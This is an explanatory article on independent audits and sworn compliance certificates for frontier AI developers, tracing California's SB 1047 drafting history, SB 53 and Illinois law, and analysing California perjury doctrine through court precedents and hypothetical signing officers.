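# Annual independent audits and compliance certificates under penalty of perjury in AI regulation

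## What an independent audit and a sworn compliance certificate are

In an independent audit, an outside party examines a company against stated criteria and issues a signed report. A compliance certificate is a signed statement from a company officer to a regulator that the company has met specified duties. If the officer signs under penalty of perjury, wilfully misstating a material fact in the certificate is a crime for which the officer can go to prison. Both tools come from older fields such as financial reporting. Legislators have recently tried to apply them to the companies that build the most capable AI models, whose work regulators can hardly observe directly.

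As of December 2026, no law in force combines independent audits with sworn compliance certificates for these companies. An earlier version of California's SB 1047 would have required a compliance certificate under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed the perjury clause in August 2024. The version they passed, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required an annual audit and a compliance statement signed by a senior officer, enforced only by civil penalties. Illinois enacted an annual audit requirement in July 2026 and was the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois audits start in 2028, and the law does not require a sworn certificate. California's privacy rules already require sworn certificates, but these cover duties to protect personal data.

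### Why the regulator depends on the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, illustrates this dependence. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out their own rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Such documents are generally called safety frameworks, though SB 1047 called its version a "safety and security protocol". SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute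 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

The company must describe in the framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only in-house. SB 53 lets the company choose the thresholds and safeguards.

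The state then receives mostly the company's own account. The developer publishes its framework and a report on each new model, and may black out trade secrets and security details. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models. Employees and members of the public can also report problems, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the summaries against the underlying records. In July 2025, legislators added a duity to retain an outside evaluator, but they removed it before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

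*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that more publication would not close the gap, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. From public documents alone, a reader usually cannot tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. A company may also use a dangerous model only internally, where outside testers cannot reach it. The paper also describes a conflict of interest, since the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a firm that wants to release it, and may come under pressure to sign off in time for a launch.

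The proposal's evidence that outsiders find problems is real but only partly relevant to a compliance regime. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and identified safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These were technical tests of particular models and did not check whether a company had kept its own rules. Some of the people behind the proposal also work for testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably gain work from an audit requirement.

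### The two tools and the chain of checks

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which includes verification and evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power a training run used. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Lawmakers have mostly asked for a narrower compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company did what the law or its own framework requires, not whether its models are safe.

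Much of a compliance audit concerns internal controls, the procedures a company uses to make sure that staff follow its rules and to detect when they don't. If the rule is that no model ships without a biology test, one control is a release system that blocks the launch until the test result is on file. Another is a weekly check of the log by someone outside the product team. Two California laws of September 2026 define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Examining controls lets an auditor cover a year's work without rechecking every decision, but the auditor must then infer from a procedure that looks sound that the decisions they never saw followed the rules.

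Two reports titled "independent audit" can therefore justify very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditor got to see and test. The amount of trust a report justifies is usually called its assurance level. Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for it. At the lower steps, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, and only at the top step can the auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest step and judged the upper two not yet feasible.

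A certificate doesn't require the company to give anyone access, since its author already works there. One executive, the signing officer, tells the regulator that the company has met its obligations and is personally responsible for that statement. In a large company, the signing officer will have seen little of the evidence firsthand, and so may ask subordinates to sign internal statements about their own departments, which lawyers call sub-certifications.

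When the two tools are used together, engineers run the tests that the framework requires and file the results. Their managers sub-certify, and the officer relies on their statements when signing the certificate. The auditor reviews the files, interviews staff and compares what happened with the criteria, either before or after the officer signs, depending on the law. The regulator reads the certificate and the audit report and decides whether to ask questions or go to court. If the officer lied under penalty of perjury, a prosecutor can bring charges and a court can impose a sentence.

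The auditor is the only one in this chain who is outside the company and also sees the evidence. The regulator reads two documents, both based on the same company records. If an engineer runs a test badly and records the result in good faith, the error can reach the regulator without anyone lying. The threat of prison applies directly only to the officer, and it affects the others only to the extent that it makes the officer ask the staff harder questions.

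### Three things a signature can attest

An officer may be asked to sign a statement that an independent audit took place, that the company complied, or that its models are safe. People who talk about "certifying safety" can easily confuse these claims.

A hypothetical developer's framework requires staff to put a fixed set of biology questions to every new model and to hold back any model that answers more than half correctly. The company releases four models in a year, and an auditor finds from the files that nobody tested the third. The officer can truthfully certify that an audit took place but not that the company complied, even though the third model may be far too weak to help anyone make a weapon. If staff had tested all four models and each had scored under half, both certificates would be true. The fourth model could still be dangerous if the questions were badly chosen and a patient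 user could get from it the instructions that the test was supposed to catch.

Complying and being safe differ more in AI than in most fields because the company writes much of the standard it must meet. Under SB 53, a large developer may change its framework whenever it likes if it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Some legislators have tried to separate the two questions in legislation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 813 would have set up a commission to write "minimum compliance standards" for whether a system meets the state's legal requirements, and separate "advanced safety standards" for systems that go well beyond those requirements.

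The three sentences also differ in how well they suit an oath. An officer can quickly check whether an audit took place, but that fact reveals little about the company's conduct. Compliance is also a fact, but it consists of many smaller facts spread over a year and across departments. A claim of safety is largely a forecast, so a prosecutor who wanted to show that an officer lied about it would have to prove what she privately expected her models to do. In general, the more the regulator would learn from a sentence, the harder it is to prove that the signer knew it was false.

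### What makes a false certificate perjury

A person can commit perjury in a written statement, without testifying in court. Section 118 of the California Penal Code (FindLaw, *California Code, Penal Code*) covers anyone who certifies something under penalty of perjury, where state law permits that form, and wilfully states as true a material matter that he or she knows to be false. Where the law calls for a sworn statement, section 2015.5 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure (FindLaw, *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure*) generally allows an unsworn one with the same force, if the signer dates it and declares "under penalty of perjury that the foregoing is true and correct". Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Kulshreshta v. First Union*, the declaration must expressly invoke California law unless it names a place of signing in the state, which matters for companies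 with offices elsewhere.

The clearest guide to the other elements of perjury is the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025). The prosecution must prove that the statement was false, and one witness's contradicting testimony is not enough. The statement must also be material. In court proceedings, that means it would probably influence the outcome, but in its notes to the instruction, the Council warns judges against using this definition for disclosure forms that the law requires people to file. A compliance certificate looks more like such a form than like testimony, so a judge would probably have to find another definition. Finally, the signer must have delivered the document to someone else, intending it to circulate as true, so signing a false certificate without delivering it is not perjury.

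The main difficulty is the signer's state of mind. She must have known that the statement was false, known that she was making it under penalty of perjury, and intended to certify falsely. If she actually believed the statement, she is not guilty, however mistaken she was, so an officer whose staff deceived her has not committed perjury. But under another rule in the instruction, making an unqualified statement without knowing whether it is true is equivalent to making one known to be false. An executive who signs "the company complied" without having looked into it therefore risks committing perjury, and has reason to prefer "to the best of my knowledge" if the law allows her to choose the words.

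An audit report can be evidence for or against an officer accused of certifying compliance falsely. If she had received a report listing three breaches, that is strong evidence that she knew of them when she signed the certificate. A clean report helps her show that she honestly believed the company complied, even if the auditor was careless.

Federal law is similar. *Perjury generally* (18 U.S.C. § 1621, in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's 2011 edition) applies to a person who wilfully signs as true a material matter "which he does not believe to be true". California instead requires knowledge that the statement is false, a slightly different test. *28 U.S. Code § 1746* allows unsworn declarations in nearly the same words as California's law. Federal perjury carries up to five years in prison, a fine, or both. In California the sentence is two, three or four years, according to Counsel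 Stack's *California § 126*.

### The civil alternative

Lawmakers can also punish false statements without requiring an oath. SB 53 forbids a large frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own framework. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* sets out a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. The developer pays the penalty, and the executive who approved the statement faces no fine or prison term under this clause. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of them and far less for the leading ones. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

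The civil rule is broader than perjury in one respect. SB 53 excuses a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances, whereas sincere belief alone defeats a charge of perjury. If an executive sincerely but carelessly announces that her company has followed its framework, the company may have to pay, even though she would commit no crime by swearing to the same statement in a certificate.

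## California's SB 1047: an annual audit and a certificate under penalty of perjury

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. For two months that summer, its text required both outside audits and a yearly compliance certificate under penalty of perjury. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between 7 February and 3 September, and legislators rewrote both clauses several times in that period.

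The bill covered models that a developer trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some large fine-tuned versions of them. Unlike SB 53, it had no revenue threshold. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

### How the two clauses changed

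At first, the certification under penalty of perjury covered a prediction about a model the developer had not yet trained. Under the version of 20 March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), developers had to decide before training a model whether they could make a "positive safety determination". This required them to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that made the determination certified it under penalty of perjury to the Frontier Model Division, a state office the bill would have created, and was then exempt from most of the other duties. A developer that could not make it had to adopt safeguards and submit an annual certification of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

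The 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also required the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury. The determination had become a "limited duty exemption", for which a developer needed only "reasonable assurance", short of full or practical certainty, that the model was not hazardous. A developer that claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. The text mentioned outside audits only as one way for developers to make sure, "as appropriate", that staff followed the safety protocol.

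The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a developer would have to train a model to find out whether it qualified for the exemption, yet could not start training until it knew. This overstated the problem, because developers could also train without an exemption if they adopted the bill's safeguards. But the next committee to examine the bill also found it confusing to require an assessment of a model that did not exist yet. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its amendments removed the exemption, so executives would no longer have to swear to a prediction about an untrained model. The amendments kept the yearly certificate under penalty of perjury and required an outside auditor's approval from 2028. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the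 day had used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under the bill, so no company yet had a model to certify.

On 3 July, the California Legislature replaced the auditor's approval with a yearly audit, also starting in 2028. The largest changes came in August, after objections from industry and others. Calvin summarised these changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener removed the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, and the certificate became a "statement of compliance" to the Attorney General. The same amendments moved the first audits from 2028 to 2026, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and the Legislature enrolled it on 3 September, finalising the text for the governor.

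| | 5 June | 3 July | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly certificate | Under penalty of perjury, unless the model is exempt | Under penalty of perjury | Unsworn statement |
| Signing officer | Chief technology officer or more senior | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Certificate on release | Sworn, no later than 30 days after release | Sworn, within 30 days of first release | Unsworn, within 30 days of first release or first use beyond training and evaluation |
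| Yearly outside audit | Not required | From 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2026 |
| State control of auditors | Optional accreditation | Non-binding guidance | Binding regulations, due by 1 January 2027 |
| Civil penalty for a developer's harmless breach | Yes, from 2026 | Yes, from 2026 | Only if it creates an imminent risk |

### What the officer had to put her name to

The officer would have certified compliance with only one section of the bill, but that section contained nearly all of a developer's duties. In the enrolled text, the developer had to secure a model against theft and tampering before training it, build the ability to shut it down, and write and follow a safety and security protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also had to report safety incidents to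 the Attorney General within 72 hours.

The same section barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. On a plain reading, an officer who certified compliance with the whole section also certified that no model on sale carried such a risk. SB 1047 therefore never fully separated compliance from safety. The June amendments removed the sworn prediction about models that did not yet exist, but under the July text the officer would still have sworn to a judgement that experts could honestly dispute, about models already in use.

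A signature alone was not enough. The officer's document had to cover three matters, which changed little between the July and the enrolled texts:

- the critical harms that the model might reasonably cause or enable, how serious they could be, and what the developer had found when it assessed them;
- the risk that the safety and security protocol might fail to prevent those harms even if everyone followed it;
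- how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed, the testing or other evaluation behind the statement, and contact details for any third parties she relied on.

At the hypothetical developer with the fixed set of biology questions, the officer would describe under the first heading what kind of weapon the model might help someone make and how the model did on the questions. Under the second, she would estimate how likely the questions are to miss something, even though staff asked all of them. Under the third, she might list the test logs and release records she read, mention that a separate team repeated one of the tests, and name the outside laboratory that wrote the questions.

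The second item is unusual for a compliance document because it requires the company to describe the limits of the rules it has just certified following. This would have given the state information that a bare certificate leaves out, but it would also have given the officer a reason to write as blandly as possible. If she called the remaining risk substantial and the company released the model anyway, her statement would be evidence that the company knew it was breaking the ban on unreasonable risk.

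The officer's account of how she verified compliance suits an oath much better than a claim about whether a model poses an unreasonable risk, which is open to argument. The account consists of facts about her own conduct, such as whether she read the test logs. Having to list the materials she reviewed would also have made it hard for her to sign without reviewing any. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added this requirement in June, replacing a clause that would have let the Frontier Model Division ask for any other useful information. The requirement stayed in the bill after the perjury penalty was removed.

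Another clause would have made it harder for officers to plead ignorance. It required developers to run an internal channel through which employees could anonymously report suspected violations. At least once a quarter, developers had to share each report and the response to it with officers and directors whom the report did not implicate. An officer signing a yearly certificate would normally have received four batches of complaints from staff. The July text already contained this duty, so for a short time the bill both made false certification a crime and required a process that would have produced evidence of what the officer knew.

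In August, legislators also softened the wording of what the signing officer had to supply. The July text required "the nature and magnitude of critical harms" that a model might cause, while the enrolled text required an assessment of them. In July, the protocol also had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk. The enrolled text instead required protections that would satisfy a duty of "reasonable care", which Calvin described as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. An officer can more easily vouch for the care her company took than for an outcome, so this change would have helped a signer even if the bill had kept the oath.

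The July text required "a developer" to submit a certificate under penalty of perjury when a model was released, but the clause did not specify who would sign it or what it had to contain. The enrolled text required the same signer and contents as the yearly statement. It also started the 30-day period when the developer first used the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so using a new model to work on the company's own software would have counted. The yearly duty applied only while a model remained in commercial or public use, so a model used only within the company would apparently have required just one statement.

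Removing the Frontier Model Division from the bill also removed the requirement that the state review the certificates. The July text required the Division to review them every year, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. The Division could charge developers a fee for submitting a certificate, which would have helped pay for the work. The enrolled text sent the statements to the Attorney General but did not require the office to review them or publish anything about them.

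### What the auditor had to do

The enrolled text required each developer of a covered model, from 1 January 2026, to retain an outside auditor every year to examine its compliance with the same section that the officer vouched for. To make this audit workable, legislators also required the safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Without that rule, a developer could fill its protocol with promises to take appropriate measures, and an auditor would have nothing definite to check.

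The enrolled bill required the developer to give the auditor access to unredacted materials as far as the audit needed them, which the July text did not. It did not mention access to the models or interviews with staff, and it did not require the auditor to run any tests. A careful auditor might have insisted on all of these, but one who only read files could probably have met the bill's literal requirements. The report's level of assurance would have depended heavily on which approach the auditor took.

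The report had to include a detailed assessment of the developer's steps to comply, any instances of noncompliance, and recommendations for improving the company's procedures. It also had to assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the company had put senior people in charge of compliance and given them real power. That power matters because a compliance chief whom the product team can overrule is a weak control, even if all the paperwork is complete. The lead auditor had to sign the report and certify its results, so the bill made one named person at the auditor and one at the developer each answerable for a document.

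The July version of the bill required the officer to enclose the latest audit report with the sworn certificate, starting in 2028. The Division would have received any finding of a breach together with a sworn statement that the company complied. The enrolled text separated the two documents. It required the developer to publish a redacted report and send the same copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. The developer also had to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was available and for five years after that.

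The developer could have redacted only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that the law treats as confidential. But it would have been redacting a report about its own conduct, and readers outside the Attorney General's office could not have checked the redactions, because the unredacted report was exempt from California's public records law. Calvin expected the audits to help keep redactions honest. That is plausible for the safety protocol, since the auditor would see the full text and could compare it with the published version. It is less convincing for the audit report, which the developer would redact after the auditor had finished.

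### Accreditation and what replaced it

Under the spring versions of the bill, the Frontier Model Division would have set up an optional scheme for accrediting third parties, who could then certify that developers followed best practices. Accreditation would have lasted three years, with a possible extension. The June amendments would have made certification mandatory from 2028, barring developers from using a covered model or making it available without a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor.

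This would have given private auditors considerable power, because an auditor could have delayed a launch by refusing to issue the certificate. The state would have decided who could be an auditor. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection insisted that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". The state would have licensed only the auditors, though a developer waiting to release a model might have seen little difference.

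On 3 July, thirteen days after the scheme entered the bill, legislators deleted both the certificate and the accreditation process, and told the Division to issue nonbinding guidance on best practices for audits. The annual audit that replaced the scheme reviewed what the developer had already done. If the auditor found a serious breach, the auditor recorded it in the report, and the model could stay on the market unless the Attorney General went to court.

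In August, binding regulations replaced the guidance. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, had to issue them by 1 January 2027 and every year after, to ensure "the integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness of the auditing process". The regulations had to be consistent with federal guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with seats for industry and for experts in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, had to approve them before they took effect.

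Regulations can control how auditors work, but the enrolled text did not create a list of state-approved auditors, so the state had no approval to withdraw from a bad one. The developer could hire anyone who conducted audits "consistent with best practices for auditors". The bill also left the agency to define independence. It barred Board members from having a financial interest in a company they regulated, but it had no similar rule for auditors, who might have wanted to sell consulting services to the developer they audited or win next year's contract.

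The schedule was also a problem, because audits were to start a year before the regulations were due. Unless the agency finished early, the first audits would have taken place without binding rules on independence or method, when hardly anyone had audited a frontier developer. The July text had allowed more than three years to prepare.

### Penalties in the enrolled text

Under the enrolled text, only the Attorney General could sue for penalties, and only in civil court. An employee harmed by a breach of the bill's whistleblower rules could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. A developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for a later one. Those limits would have been about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the $100 million threshold, and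 $100 million and $300 million for a training run that cost $1 billion. SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation.

These large penalties applied only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The July text had no such condition for civil penalties, so a developer that skipped its audit or filed a false certificate after the start of 2026 could have owed up to 10 per cent of its training cost even if nobody was harmed. The officer might also have faced a perjury charge.

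In August, legislators removed both of these sanctions, which left little in the bill to punish a false statement of compliance before any harm occurred. The Attorney General could still have sought damages, legal costs and an injunction, such as an order to hire an auditor. Calvin also pointed to existing state law on submitting false documents to a public agency, which would have applied to the statements. But the bill required the developer to submit them and set no penalty for the officer who signed. SB 53 has far lower maximum penalties but is stricter on this point, because a developer can face a penalty for a materially false statement about its compliance even if no harm follows.

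The two documents would still have mattered in a lawsuit after a disaster. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have had to consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it had followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. An audit report would have directly addressed most of these considerations. Under the bill, they were "relevant but not conclusive", so a clean audit would have helped a developer but not protected it from liability.

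Under SB 1047, an auditor who lied in a report could have owed a civil penalty even if the lie did no harm, while a developer that told a similarly harmless lie in its statement of compliance would not have. The California Legislature capped auditors' penalties at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and $10 million in total for related violations, and it applied the same limits to companies that run large computing clusters. These amounts were small compared with the training costs at stake. A $50,000 penalty might not have worried a large audit firm much, although a public finding that it had lied probably would have.

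This clause contains several drafting errors. It penalises an auditor for violating paragraph (6) of the audit subdivision, but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the report and puts no duty on the auditor. Paragraph (7) prohibits auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation. Calvin described the penalty as one for auditors who knowingly make such misrepresentations, so legislators almost certainly meant (7).

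This slip would probably have mattered little. The clause also penalises an auditor who intentionally or recklessly violates any other provision of the subdivision, including paragraph (7). A misrepresentation violates paragraph (7) only if the auditor makes it knowingly, so the violation would nearly always be intentional too, and the Attorney General could have sought a penalty on that ground.

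Another error in the same sentence looks more serious. The $50,000 limit applies to "a first violation of Section 22604", which is the section on computing clusters. Read literally, the clause sets no specific amount for an auditor's first violation, and an auditor's lawyer could have argued that there was nothing to pay. A court might well have read the clause as legislators evidently intended. The audit subdivision also mistakenly cites the Government Code passage on computing thresholds, instead of the one on audits, for the agency's regulations. That mistake matters less because the penalty clause refers to the whole section containing both passages.

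### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, he highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered. The bill's coverage determined which companies would need an auditor and a signing officer, but the firm's account mentions no complaint about either requirement. The oath had been removed from the bill about six weeks earlier, so Newsom never had to decide whether an AI executive should risk prison for a false certificate. The yearly audit returned in Illinois in 2026, without a sworn certificate.

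## The dispute over perjury for executives who sign

In the summer of 2024, SB 1047's author, Scott Wiener, and the bill's critics argued over whether its perjury clause could send an AI developer to prison for an honest mistake. Wiener dropped the clause in August, so no court ruled on it. But California judges had already answered much of the question in cases about a forged deed, a drug prescription, a policeman's tax returns and a mayor's disclosure forms.

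### The letters of 2024

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter against the bill in June that roughly 140 AI start-ups signed. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, the signatories argued that people who misuse a language model should be held responsible for the misuse, because developers often cannot predict every application. They added that a penalty of perjury meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

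Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website urging voters to lobby against the bill. a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha* made a narrower claim about perjury than Y Combinator did, warning that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the Frontier Model Division. That is roughly right if the misrepresentation is deliberate. Y Combinator's version is wrong because perjury punishes false statements, not a failure to foresee something.

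Wiener answered both firms on 1 July in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, and that people already sign tax returns and driving licence applications under penalty of perjury. He said perjury did not cover good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about how a model would perform, or harms that the model later caused. He also argued that the bill's cost threshold excluded start-ups.

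In its reply of 2 August, a16z (2024) conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but made a better argument. An officer would have to swear to the size of the harms a model might cause and to the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Nobody can state these precisely, so she would have to choose which risks to mention, and she might fear prosecution for leaving out a terrible but very unlikely one. Her lawyers would tell her to list every risk, and the state would learn less from the longer list.

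To support this last point, a16z cited a study of financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. The study concerns the volume of disclosure, so it would apply equally to a long unsworn report. The firm's legal worry is also weaker than it looks, since an officer who omits a risk because she thinks it negligible has not lied about it, though she might still be reluctant to defend the omission to a prosecutor.

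*California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised a similar complaint, questioning how a team of developers could declare a model's possible harms under penalty of perjury when leading researchers are unsure what those harms might be. One answer is that the officer could have truthfully sworn that she was uncertain. Since the bill's wording was what the model "might reasonably cause", "we do not know, and here is what we tested" would have been an honest reply.

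Anthropic, which would have had to file certificates itself, asked for many changes to the bill in a letter of 23 July (Anthropic, 2024). It listed the removal of criminal penalties and terms like "perjury" among the minor ones. But it wanted the state to keep the power to act against a company that made materially false statements about its safety protocol, even before any harm occurred. a16z also wanted the oath removed but proposed no other way to punish false statements.

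The August amendments gave Anthropic less than it had asked for on that point. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* reported that the bill now imposed only civil penalties for false statements, but those penalties applied only where the violation caused harm or created an imminent risk. Anthropic (2024) nevertheless told Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", and praised the duty to be honest about safety protocols without mentioning perjury. It later argued that a law should explicitly forbid companies from lying about compliance with their frameworks, as SB 53 now does.

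The Washington think tank Brookings reviewed the dispute in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (27 September 2024). It counted the jail claim among the misrepresentations but treated whether criminal liability was wise as a separate question. It said that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove, so dropping the penalty might not make much difference. But it also said that the harms at issue were so large that a deliberate lie about a safety protocol might deserve a criminal penalty. Brookings gave no figures for how often prosecutors charge perjury.

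### How courts read section 125

Wiener's summary of perjury as an intentional lie left out section 125 of the California Penal Code (reproduced by FindLaw). That section treats an unqualified statement that a person does not know to be true as if the person knew it was false. Taken alone, it should alarm any executive who certifies the work of hundreds of engineers.

The California Supreme Court rejected that reading in 1898 in *People v. Von Tiedeman*. Von Tiedeman had stood trial for trying to file a forged deed in San Francisco, and his defence was that a woman had tricked him by posing as the landowner. When counsel showed him a photograph and asked if it was the same woman, he answered "Certainly." Prosecutors later charged him with perjury over that answer. The trial judge told the jury that if the photograph showed someone else, Von Tiedeman could not have known it was the same woman,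 so his unqualified answer was perjury even if he believed it.

The Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Garoutte wrote that, by the trial judge's logic, a witness who honestly mistook Sunday night for Saturday night would belong in prison. Section 125 only supplements the definition of perjury in section 118, which requires the speaker to act wilfully. The prosecution must therefore prove that the speaker was aware he did not know whether the statement was true, and that he intended others to take it as fact. Someone who makes a false statement he believes is not a perjurer, even if a little checking would have shown him the truth.

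Later judges have not always been so careful. In *People v. Bass*, an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man who had testified that a doctor gave him narcotics and a prescription, although the doctor said he had never seen Bass before the court proceedings began. Fourt (1959) wrote that speaking "rashly and recklessly" about something one does not know might well be perjury. But the court also found that Bass was determined to deceive it, so the remark did not decide the case, and it cannot override a Supreme Court decision.

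That court repeated Garoutte's test a century after he wrote it. Werdegar's opinion in *People v. Hagen* (1998) also undermines part of a16z's letter. The firm had cited the state's general jury instructions to argue that "willfulness" meant willingness to do the act and knowledge of the relevant facts. Werdegar gave perjury as an example of a crime for which willfulness means more than choosing to act.

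The two opinions differ on whether an officer commits perjury if she signs without knowing whether the company complied, and it turns out that it did. Garoutte thought that a witness who knows he is ignorant of the facts is guilty even if his testimony happens to be true. Werdegar wrote that the general crime of perjury requires proof of falsity, so today the officer would probably be safe from conviction. An officer who finds an error and reports it is also in a better position, because under the Judicial Council of California's instruction, jurors may treat an attempt to correct a statement as a sign that the signer did not intend to certify falsely.

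### Four officers

Suppose the July text of SB 1047 had become law, and the hypothetical developer whose protocol requires asking every new model a fixed set of biology questions had to file its certificate. Four invented officers, Adams, Baker, Cole and Diaz, each sign for the company in a different scenario.

Adams knows that nobody put the questions to the third model, but she signs anyway because the model is already on sale. This is perjury if the omission was material. The closest precedent on materiality is *People v. Hedgecock*, in which San Diego mayor Roger Hedgecock had signed financial disclosure forms under penalty of perjury and left out large contributions. Kennard (1990) held that an omission from such a form is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important in judging the politician's fitness for office or freedom from bias. A judge in Adams's case might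 ask whether the missing test would have mattered to the Frontier Model Division when it reviewed the certificate. A skipped biology test surely would have mattered, while a test that staff filed two days late might not have.

Baker asks his deputy for the test logs, and the deputy gives him a forged one. Baker reads it, believes it and signs the certificate. He is not guilty of perjury because he believed what he signed. The deputy lied to Baker but swore nothing to the state, so the state has received a false certificate without anyone committing perjury by signing it.

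Cole signs without asking anyone whether staff ran the tests. If she realises that she doesn't know, and still wants the state to take her word for it, section 125 makes her as guilty as Adams. If she lazily assumes that they ran them, she is innocent. Only Cole knows which it was, and she will naturally say that she assumed they did.

That defence would have been much weaker under the July text, which also required Cole to list what she had reviewed. If she listed logs she had never opened, she would be lying about her own conduct, and a prosecutor would hardly need section 125. An empty list would show the Division that she had not checked.

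A real case like Cole's arose among California's lawyers, who must take continuing-education classes and report to the State Bar that they have done so. A lawyer named Yee reported that she had complied, but a random audit found that she had not. According to the State Bar Court of California, she could not find a record of some of the classes and thought she might have confused them with classes from the previous reporting period. The judge found gross negligence and recommended probation with a suspended penalty. The California Bar Journal reported that by the fifth year of these audits, the Bar had disciplined 67 lawyers as a result of them. The Bar can punish careless certification that would not amount to perjury, because it controls who may practise law, but no comparable body controls who may run an AI company.

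Diaz makes sure that staff have run every test. He then writes that the model adds little to what a would-be attacker could learn elsewhere. Six months later, someone uses the model to make a pathogen. Wiener is right that Diaz has not committed perjury, because Diaz believed what he wrote.

But suppose that Diaz had told a colleague the day before that no one knew how risky the model was, and then certified without qualification that it posed no unreasonable risk. A prosecutor could argue under section 125 that he knew he did not know whether the statement was true. The crime would be claiming a certainty he did not have, whether or not he should have foreseen the attack. This is the closest the law comes to what the critics fear, and Diaz could have avoided it by stating his doubts in the certificate.

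### Reasons to make an officer swear

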